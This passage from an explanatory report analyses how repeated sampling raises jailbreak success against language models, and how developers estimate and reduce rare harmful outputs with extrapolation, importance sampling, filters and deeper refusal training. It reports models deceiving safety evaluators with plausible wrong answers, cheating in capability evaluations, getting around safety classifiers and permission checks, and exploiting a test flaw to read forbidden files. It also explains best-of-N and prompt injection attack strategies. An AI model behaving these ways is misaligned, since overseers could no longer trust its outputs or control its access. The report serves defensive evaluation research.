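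These errors can change which attack looks strongest. On one small model in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N with altered text had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flags that are right. This is crude because a request with several flagged replies is more likely to have a harmful one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. In the example with 9.1% precision, ten flags would include at least one harmful reply 61% of the time.

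Few of the harmful answers in the older results on closed models were false alarms. When people checked the flagged replies, Hughes and colleagues found false positive rates of 1% to 5% for the ordinary GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, but the rate was 43% for a model with a defence called circuit breaking.

### Four scores for one experiment

Nguyen and colleagues' October 2026 study shows how much the definition of success matters. They used a language model as the judge for the earlier finding that Llama 2 answered half of 50 unchanged requests within 100 attempts. They also used two other automatic methods and an informal manual review.

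| Judging method | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model following written criteria | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The first method counts an attack as successful if even one of 100 replies lacks a standard refusal phrase, so incoherent text can count as a success. In the same study's main benchmark, the researchers translated requests into less common languages and the replies back into English. This attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when scored by refusal wording, but in only 2.7% when scored by the model judge. For one model, 31 of the 50 final replies were just translations of the request.

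The manual review confirmed most of the answers that the model judge had counted as successes, which supports the lower figures. But the review depended on one researcher's subjective judgement, and the tested model is small and old, so 42% is not a useful estimate for the closed models of 2026.

Even the strictest automatic method did not check whether the answers were correct. It scores a refusal as zero and any other reply by how specific and convincing it is, and the grader is told to choose the higher rating when unsure. A detailed, confident but wrong answer can therefore score as well as a correct one. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have the same limit, since the labellers rated whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work.

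### When the attacker cannot check the answer

An attacker without expertise is in much the same position as these judges. Suppose 30% of the answers a model gives when it complies are correct. Someone who can recognise a refusal but not a technical error has a 30% chance of choosing a correct answer, whether they have collected one answer or 100. Collecting more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but the attacker still can't tell which.

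*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that common ways of choosing an answer from many samples, such as taking the most common one, do not always keep improving as the number of samples grows. Iyengar reports that when one older model was tested on a set of mathematics problems, at least one sample was correct for 98% of them, but the most common answer was correct for about 43%.

An attacker can also test answers by acting on them, but this takes time and money and may expose them. Suppose the attacker gains 1 from a correct answer and loses c from a wrong one. Acting on an answer that is correct with probability q is worthwhile only if q > c(1 − q). For the first flag in the earlier example, q is 9.1%, so the loss from a wrong answer must be less than a tenth of the gain from a correct one. When Stroebl and colleagues set the loss at four times the gain in their programming tests, the best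 number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computing, and it fell to zero when the loss was high enough.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how well novices judge technical answers. Participants worked on difficult biology questions and computer-based tasks, some with 2025 language models and others with only the internet. Of those with models, 83.1% tried to verify the output. But when they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

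The same study shows that checking answers matters less when the model is reliable. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Many novices would have done better by trusting the model more. So a lack of expertise limits an attacker most when the model's compliant answers are often wrong.

How often jailbroken answers are wrong depends on both the attack and the model. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. More recent models lose much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found an average relative loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning.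 They advise developers arguing that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making its answers worse.

Zhu and colleagues tried ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak and benchmark, then used the correct answers to pick the best one. An attacker without those answers would probably do somewhat worse. However, longer and more complex jailbreaks tended to cause larger losses, so an attack that only repeats a plain request may lose less than these averages suggest.

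*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models answered harmful requests with text that sounded harmful but was subtly incorrect. Every output-based monitor in the study misclassified these replies as harmful, and more capable models were better at producing them. Researchers could detect them from the model's internal activations, which an outsider cannot see. Such replies raise an attacker's false positive rate and make the model look less safe to its provider than it is.

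Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Their experiment compared people with and without language models, so it did not test this claim directly. A provider that gave such answers would also mislead legitimate researchers whose requests looked dangerous.

### Violations and real help

A reply can break a provider's rules without giving the user anything new. Researchers often use "uplift" to mean real help, an improvement over what the person could have done with a web search or a weaker model whose weights are public. Refusal tests do not measure uplift. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks of older models were hallucinations, or text the model made up.

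Comparisons with web search give different results for written and practical work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Most participants who had access to models (89.6%) reported no difficulty with safeguards, so repeated sampling would have added little.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks that mimic the production of a virus. One group used language models and the internet, and the other used the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers were off. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with models requested materials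 sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's.

So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a sizeable benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The trial still shows that compliant answers may not be enough for someone who lacks practical skill.

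A weaker model is a harder baseline to beat because an attacker may be able to use one without safeguards. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five of their benchmarks. If the best available open model were at Sonnet 4.5's level, a successful jailbreak of Opus 4.6 could therefore provide real help. But the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and in a preliminary test on a longer task, jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%.

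Nguyen and colleagues point out that a harmful activity may require correct and practical information, while harassment may require only the message. Someone who wants an abusive letter can judge the result by reading it. An attacker can also get help without any single violation by splitting a task into requests that each look harmless.

### Harms that check themselves

Software partly avoids the verification problem, because an attacker can run a program to see whether it works. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish perfect checks, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, from imperfect ones, such as ordinary software tests. In their study, programs that passed the standard tests sometimes failed on unusual inputs or ran too slowly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability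 evaluations. A model can appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the task or its environment.

These errors matter less when the test is the attacker's actual goal. A program meant to open a locked file either opens it or does not, so f is close to zero. With p = 0.0001, reducing f from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the share of first flags that are real successes from 9% to 91%. A person with little expertise can then benefit from thousands of samples, as long as each test takes little effort and is private. If the only realistic test is against someone else's live system, failed attempts may alert the owner. A private copy avoids this, but a program that works on the copy may still fail on the real system.

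## Estimating rare harmful outputs before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can sample its replies and count the harmful ones. This works for common failures, but rare ones require so many samples that researchers have developed indirect ways to estimate p, the elicitation probability.

### What a clean test rules out

If every request had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, a test that sampled one reply to each of 300 requests would find no harmful replies 97% of the time.

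A clean result still puts an upper limit on p. Suppose a tester samples n replies to one request and none is harmful, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Any p that makes this probability less than 5% is implausible, so the limit is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, one clean reply to a request shows only that the chance of a harmful reply is below 95%, and 100 clean replies show that it is below about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher takes about 30,000 clean replies to each request, or 9.4 million for the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. These limits assume that the judge catches every harmful reply. If it misses half of them, the limits for 100 and 30,000 replies double.

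When each request is tried only once, the test limits the average chance of a harmful reply across requests. If 1,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful replies, that average is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. An average of 0.25% could mean that every request has a 0.25% chance of getting a harmful reply, or that one request in 400 always gets one and the rest never do. In the first case, an attacker can get a harmful reply to any request in about 400 attempts. In the second, most requests never work, but a few work on the first attempt.

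If an output is too rare to appear in the samples, they provide almost no information about how rare it is. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

### Extrapolating from the ten most dangerous inputs

Two inputs that both get refused can have very different values of p. Jones and colleagues use these differences to forecast the highest p that will occur among many more inputs than the developer has tested. (Forecasts based on the Beta distribution extend the number of attempts at each request instead.) Their method has four steps:

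1. Estimate p for each input in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Since −ln p is the difficulty E from the scaling laws above, the score is −ln E, and easier inputs score higher.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the highest score to expect among n inputs.

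The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of the share falls linearly with the score. The highest score among n inputs then rises in proportion to ln n, so every tenfold increase in n divides the difficulty of the easiest input by the same factor.

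For example, suppose the highest p in a test of 1,000 inputs is 0.01% and the tenth-highest is 0.0001%. The tenth-highest of 1,000 marks the top 1%, so it approximates the highest p among 100 inputs. A line through these two points gives the last three rows of the table, though a real fit would use all ten of the highest values.

| Number of inputs | Difficulty of the easiest input | Its elicitation probability |
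|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who sampled each of the 1,000 inputs once would almost certainly see only refusals. The forecast is that a set of 100,000 similar inputs would include one that produces a harmful output about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues applied the method to requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 inputs for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and their base models. In most of the experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's log probabilities without sampling. This takes little compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information, so p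 can be far below the probability of getting a harmful answer.

Forecasts of the highest p among 90,000 inputs, based on 900 inputs, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, starting from as few as 100 inputs, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time and had a larger average error, probably because most inputs' scores are a poor guide to those of the most dangerous inputs.

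A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to what an attacker would see. It sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 inputs and counted a reply as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. However, 100 replies are too few to measure a p much below 1%, so these forecasts covered a narrower range than the ones based on log probabilities. In three cases out of four, the method correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

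The forecasts also worked on behaviour that no one was trying to elicit. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as resisting shutdown, and varied the accompanying general instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

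None of these forecasts went beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test set, and a provider that handles billions of requests would have to extrapolate much further. A line fitted to only ten points also depends heavily on which inputs happened to be in the test set. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast after release as new inputs arrive, which would shorten the extrapolation.

### Importance sampling

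The extrapolation needs a value of p for each input, and estimating a small p by ordinary sampling is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing replies from a different model that produces the behaviour more often, then correcting for the difference. If P(y) is the target model's probability for a reply y, Q(y) is the other model's, and h(y) is 1 when the judge counts y as harmful and 0 otherwise, then

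p = Σ_y P(y) h(y) = Σ_y Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

The second sum is an average over replies drawn from Q. With k such replies, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/k) × Σ_i [P(y_i) / Q(y_i)] h(y_i)

In the unusual-fruit example, suppose the target model answers "medlar" once in 10,000 times and an altered version does so 20% of the time. Each medlar from the altered version then counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a success. About 100 of every 500 replies from the altered version will be medlars, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, typically within about 9% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million replies to be as precise, and 500 ordinary replies would have a 95% chance of containing no medlar.

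The method can fail badly if the altered version misses some forms of the behaviour. Suppose "quince" also counts as a success. The target gives it nine times in 10,000, bringing the true p to 0.001, but the altered version gives it only once in 100,000. In 99.5% of runs, the 500 replies would contain no quince and the estimate would be about ten times too low. In the rest, a single quince would count as 90 successes and push the estimate to about 18%. The estimates are correct on average only because these rare, large overestimates offset the underestimates in almost every other run.

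Wu and Hilton applied the idea to inputs. They studied tiny models with one to four layers and asked how often random inputs would make a chosen token the most likely next token, which the models always output. They used 4.3 billion samples per model and type of input to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method was then limited to 65,536 model calls.

Importance sampling, which drew more of the inputs likely to produce the token, was the most accurate method. It works only if the search finds some inputs that produce the token. An alternative without this requirement splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats them as independent and recombines them, so that n real samples provide n² artificial ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

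Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and apply importance sampling to the replies, which is closer to the problem of an attacker who repeats a request. To make an unsafe version of the model, they compare its average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference to its activations as it writes. To keep this version close to the original, they can mix the two models' probabilities at each token, or have the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and let the original finish the reply.

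In the second case, P and Q are equal for every token after the switch, so they cancel and the correction depends only on the opening. This probably suits safety-trained models, whose training mostly affects the first few tokens. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the switching point, picking the settings that came closest to the target's own distribution conditioned on harm.

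On the StrongREJECT requests and five models described earlier, most of the method's estimates from 1,000 replies agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate a p of about 0.0001 from 500 replies. The saving was much smaller than in the medlar example because countless replies can be harmful and the ratio P/Q varies among them. Angell and colleagues also used the method to estimate how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, and the saving was larger for rarer behaviours.

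The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it does not directly check estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Those estimates could be much too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kinds of harmful reply that the original gives. The experiments also covered only single requests to models that do not reason before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the formula to reasoning models and to longer conversations with a simulated user, but did not test these extensions.

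### Why this helps developers more than attackers

The method requires the model's weights, first to alter its activations and then to calculate the probability that the original model would have written each reply. An outsider could use another model as the unsafe version, but would still need the target model's probability for every token of a text the target did not write, which ordinary chat interfaces do not provide. Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version might work with prefill and full output probabilities, which is still more access than most customers have.

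The result would also be of limited use to an attacker. Importance sampling estimates how often the closed model gives harmful replies, but the harmful replies it collects come from the unsafe version. Someone who could build that version would have no reason to keep asking the closed model. The estimates could help an attacker decide which wording to repeat, but the splitting method described earlier offers some of the same guidance using only prompts and replies.

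Needing fewer replies per input makes it practical for a developer to check many more inputs. Estimating p for 10,000 inputs takes five million replies at 500 per input, compared with 100 million at 10,000 per input.

### How far the wording shifts the estimate

Angell and colleagues used the lower-compute estimates to study 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. Grok-3 wrote the rewordings, with instructions to preserve the meaning and none to defeat refusals. The table shows the results for one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

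| Model | Estimated p, original wording | Estimated p, most effective rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The highest of 25 imprecise estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates gave similar values. On Llama-3.1-8B, a developer who tested only the original wording could have sampled a million replies without seeing a failure, while an attacker with the best rewording would need about four attempts to get one.

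A single wording is therefore a poor guide, but a collection of wordings can be informative. If F(τ) is the share of wordings with p at or below a threshold τ, the chance that at least one of n new wordings exceeds it is

P(highest p among n wordings > τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of wordings have p above 10%, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new wordings will. Angell and colleagues measured F on 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the formula gave good predictions for the other 70%. This is a fairly easy test, because they split the rewordings at random and most requests would have had some in each group. It shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, but a developer also needs to know whether they carry over to new subjects. The formula also gives no chance of a p above the highest in the test set, so estimating the chance of higher values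 requires an extrapolation like the one by Jones and colleagues.

### Automated audits

Developers also look for rare behaviour with automated audits, in which one model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the transcripts. These audits can find failures that a fixed set of requests would miss. Some tools speed up the search by shifting the target's token probabilities towards those it would have if instructed to misbehave. This produces more examples for developers to study and train against, but the share of bad transcripts no longer indicates how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

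Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an alignment assessment based on tens of thousands of targeted transcripts, along with other tests. If 30,000 transcripts contained no instance of a behaviour, the 3/n rule would only bound its average rate across the scenarios at about 1 in 10,000. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of audits, and calls this an inherent limitation.

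The same document gives examples of behaviour this rare. Monitoring of use by Anthropic staff found that Fable 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or malfunctioning permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. In one of thousands of trials, an outside tester also caught the model using a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to access. A later search found that the previous model had done the same thing on the same test without anyone noticing. These failures occurred during ordinary tasks, not in response to harmful requests, but they show how much detecting rare behaviour depends on how many transcripts someone examines.

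### What developers report by number of attempts

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, could report how attackers' success grows with repeated attempts. Anthropic's do this for prompt injection. The Fable 5.1 card, from September 2026, reports a test with 110 scenarios in which a model using a web browser encounters hidden instructions, and the attacker makes ten attempts in each scenario.

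| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Reporting both rates shows how unevenly the successes are spread. If all 110 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, a 2.64% success rate per attempt would have produced at least one success in about 26 of them. Only ten had any, so a few scenarios were much easier to attack than the rest. The zeros in the last column show only that ten attempts would succeed in fewer than about 2.7% of similar scenarios against similar attacks.

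The results also depend on more than one model, because the product passes a request to an older model when a safety filter flags it as related to cybersecurity or biology. These rerouted requests made up 16% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 but 21 of the 29 successes, 20 of them against Claude Opus 4.8. By these figures, about 17% of the attempts that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with about 0.9% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself. This is not a fair comparison of the models because the two groups contained different requests, but an attacker who noticed the difference could deliberately target Opus 4.8.

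Other Anthropic results use different tests and different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to the model's system card. The 3/n rule would put the rate for similar scenarios below 2.3%, but attacks on the same model without safeguards succeeded in 6.4% of the scenarios in the September test. Different attacks or safeguards probably explain the gap, and a limit from one set of scenarios does not apply to another. In a separate test by Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

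A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison of prompt injection tests found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for tool use, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3.

Even the most detailed cards leave out much of what an outsider needs to judge the risk from repeated sampling. They give two or three points on a curve, which are too few to tell a power law from the alternatives, and they omit the distribution of p across requests that Jones and colleagues' method requires. More importantly, these figures are for prompt injection. For direct harmful requests, Anthropic summarizes Opus 5's results as a rate of harmless replies, which does not show how the failures are spread across requests.

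### Attackers who adapt

All of these estimates assume that the test inputs resemble the ones the model will face. Jones and colleagues say that they consider only attackers who do not adapt, and they hope that future use will resemble past use. That is reasonable for accidental failures but much less so for an attacker who changes each input in response to the model's last reply.

One way to correct for this is to count a guided search as a larger number of random inputs. In Eshra and colleagues' search for very long replies, 3,700 guided prompts found about as many such replies as a million random ones would have. In the extrapolation example above, 1,000 random inputs reach a highest p of 0.01%. If a search made each input as effective as 100 random ones, the same 1,000 inputs would reach 1.7%. A developer could allow for such an attacker by extrapolating further, though the right multiplier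 depends on the attack and on whether harmfulness is as clear a signal for the search as length is.

This correction fails when attackers use a kind of input that the test set does not contain. In the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 described earlier, for example, persuasive wording did far better than fixed disguises. A forecast based only on the disguises would have given no information about the persuasive wording, however far it extrapolated.

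Published injection tests vary in how well they represent an adaptive attacker. For its September browser test, Anthropic generated attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on the newer models. The results show how well old attacks transfer, and someone who developed attacks against Fable 5.1 itself would probably do better. The 200-attempt test of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface appears to have been more demanding, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model lists its computer-use test under robustness to adaptive attackers.

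A developer can account for adaptive attackers in the forecast by changing what counts as one draw. Angell and colleagues note that the inputs could come from a particular jailbreaking method instead of ordinary users. The developer could run an adaptive attack from many starting points, record the highest p each run reached, and extrapolate to the number of attackers it expects. This would take far more computing than testing fixed inputs, and neither Angell and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues tried it. It would also cover only attacks the developer already knows how to run.

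## Lowering the chance per attempt with training and filters

A provider can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs on average by lowering p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Training makes the model less likely to write a harmful reply. Filters, which are usually separate models that classify requests and replies, block some of the harmful replies it still writes.

### What a filter does to the odds

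Suppose the model writes a harmful reply with probability p on each attempt, and a filter misses a share m of harmful replies, independently each time. An attempt succeeds only if the model writes a harmful reply and the filter misses it, so the filter lowers the chance of success from p to pm. The attacker then needs 1/m times as many attempts on average. With p = 0.001 and m = 0.05, the average number of attempts needed for one success rises from 1,000 to 20,000.

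| Attempts | Chance of success, no filter | Chance of success, filter that misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

On a test set with requests of varying difficulty, N attempts against the filter get answers to roughly as many requests as mN attempts would without it. In the earlier Beta example, this filter would cut the share of requests answered in one attempt from 9.1% to 0.5%, but would cut the share answered within 10,000 attempts only from 96% to 86%. A filter's score in a single-attempt test is therefore a poor guide to how well it stops repeated attempts.

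A second filter with the same miss rate and independent errors would cut the combined miss rate to 0.25%, so the attacker would need 400 times as many attempts as with no filter. If the second filter caught only half of what the first one missed, the attacker would need 40 times as many. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers are adopting such layering, known as defence-in-depth, to limit the damage when one safeguard fails.

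### When the same things always get through

A filter's misses may not be independent from one attempt to the next. Suppose there are 100 requests, each with p = 0.001, and two filters that both miss 5% of harmful replies overall. Filter A misses 5% of the harmful replies to every request. Filter B always blocks the answers to 95 of the requests and never blocks the answers to the other five. After 10,000 attempts at each request, an attacker would have answers to about 39 requests under filter A and five under filter B. More attempts would eventually get past filter A on every request, but would produce no further answers under filter B. Feng and colleagues allow for this levelling-off with π, the fraction of requests that are impossible. However, filter B gives no protection for the five requests whose answers it never blocks.

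A filter can also consistently miss some of the harmful replies to a request. If it always misses a certain style of answer, and 5% of the harmful replies to each request have that style, the attacker's odds are the same as under filter A. Resampling still helps the attacker because the model keeps producing different text, even though the filter always classifies the same text the same way.

An attacker who can change the wording will look for a version with a high pm, not just a high p. Suppose a plain request has p = 0.001 and the filter misses 1% of the answers (m = 0.01), while a disguised version has p = 0.0002 and the filter misses half (m = 0.5). The disguised version succeeds ten times as often, even though the model answers it less often. After Amazon researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use it,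 according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). That makes m less than 0.01 for the known method, but m could be much higher for a new one.

A filter also has no effect on traffic that does not pass through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and m was 1 for them.

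### Random and deterministic filters

Some defences add random noise to each input before classifying it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that the noise helps attackers who submit the same input repeatedly. They named this effect the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

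If a classifier uses random noise and judges an input correctly with probability r, it does so N times in a row with probability r^N, which falls towards zero as N grows unless r is 1. Fixing the noise in advance makes the classifier deterministic, so repeating an input always gives the same result. The two versions are equally accurate on average when each input is tried once, so the random one must do worse on average when inputs are repeated. The random version can still do better on particular inputs, because the fixed noise can cause some to be misclassified every time.

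Lucas and colleagues confirmed the effect with an image classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each picture. The random version was less robust to repetition than the fixed one, even with 100 copies per vote.

For a chat assistant, the benefit of a deterministic filter depends on whether it reads the request or the reply. If it reads only the request, it blocks identical requests either every time or never. A random filter that lets the same request through 5% of the time would pass about 500 of 10,000 repeats, and with p = 0.001 those would give the attacker a 39% chance of an answer. If the filter reads the reply, determinism helps less, because the model usually writes a different reply each time. Rewording the request also gives the attacker another chance to get past either kind of filter.

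Randomness can still help against an attacker who uses feedback to improve an input. Lucas and colleagues also tested attacks on image classifiers by someone who knew their internals. For two of three defences, the deterministic version was about as robust as the random one. For the third, using the same noise every time cut accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, and alternating between three noise patterns restored it. A provider of a closed model may face both repeated attempts and guided search, so a deterministic filter is not always the better choice.

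### Training refusals to hold past the opening

Let a be the chance that a reply begins without a refusal, and b the chance that such a reply goes on to be harmful. The chance of a harmful reply per attempt is then p = ab. Ordinary safety training mostly lowers a. If a = 0.002 and b = 0.5, then p = 0.001, and training that cut b to 0.05 would raise the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 1,000 to 10,000.

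In 2024, Qi and colleagues tried to lower b by training Llama 2 7B on 256 examples in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. They then ran an attack that samples replies under many temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Its success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of harmful requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

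Lyu and colleagues give a reason why more of the usual training would not have the same effect. They prove that if one update leaves the later tokens close to the base model, the next update is also concentrated on the opening. They suggest training that disrupts harmful text at later positions, as the recovery examples do.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compares recovery training with a newer method that targets harmful tokens the base model still favours. An attack that optimizes the prompt succeeded 51.0% of the time on the original Llama 2 model, 1.6% after recovery training and 0.4% after the newer method. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, given the variation between runs. In Qi and colleagues' own test of recovery training, the same attack succeeded 19.0% of the time on the same set of requests, so the benefit depends heavily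 on how researchers set up the attack.

Deeper training may also just move the problem further into the reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started replies with 500 tokens of harmful text and checked whether the model would stop. Gemma 2 9B almost never did. A version with deeper refusal training stopped in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. These results matter most where users can write the opening of a reply. For an attacker who only samples, 500 tokens of harmful text may already be a success, so recovery within the first few dozen tokens matters more.

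Another method leaves the model's weights unchanged and checks the reply at intervals. At each check, the program inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, and a simple classifier reads the model's internal activations at that point. This stopped nearly all harmful replies at every depth tested, up to 2,500 tokens into the reply. It also cut the average success rate of several prompt-based attacks from over 50% to under 3%, with few extra refusals of harmless requests.

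More recent training methods use text that the model writes before its answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that their token probabilities on harmful requests stay far from the base model's throughout the reasoning and the answer. This shows that training changed the later tokens, but it does not show how often an attacker would succeed. In *ShallowDefend*, the model first writes an assessment and commits to a decision, and training has the greatest effect around that decision. The paper argues that this removes the single weak point at the start of a reply. But overwriting the decision changed the safety of the reply, so sampling the wrong decision could probably still lead to a harmful answer.

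### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of the filters around its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters trained from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A model without safety training uses the list to write harmful and harmless examples. The researchers add translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak, then train one classifier to judge requests and another to judge replies. The reply classifier updates its score at every token and can cut a reply off partway.

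To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, here meaning one method that would get answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a usable product.

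The researchers then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards. With safety training alone, the success rate was about 14%. Adding the request classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%, so together they missed about one in 28 of the harmful replies. The 14% rate was low partly because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters.

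Some questions were much harder to get answered than others. At the half-detail standard, the most resistant question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Sharma and colleagues use the most successful participant's results to illustrate how misses affect a long project. If each step has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, a ten-step project has only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers at every step. Three independent tries at each step would raise this to 52%. That figure is probably too high, because the 60% already combines all of that participant's reports, and the questions left unanswered were presumably the hard ones.

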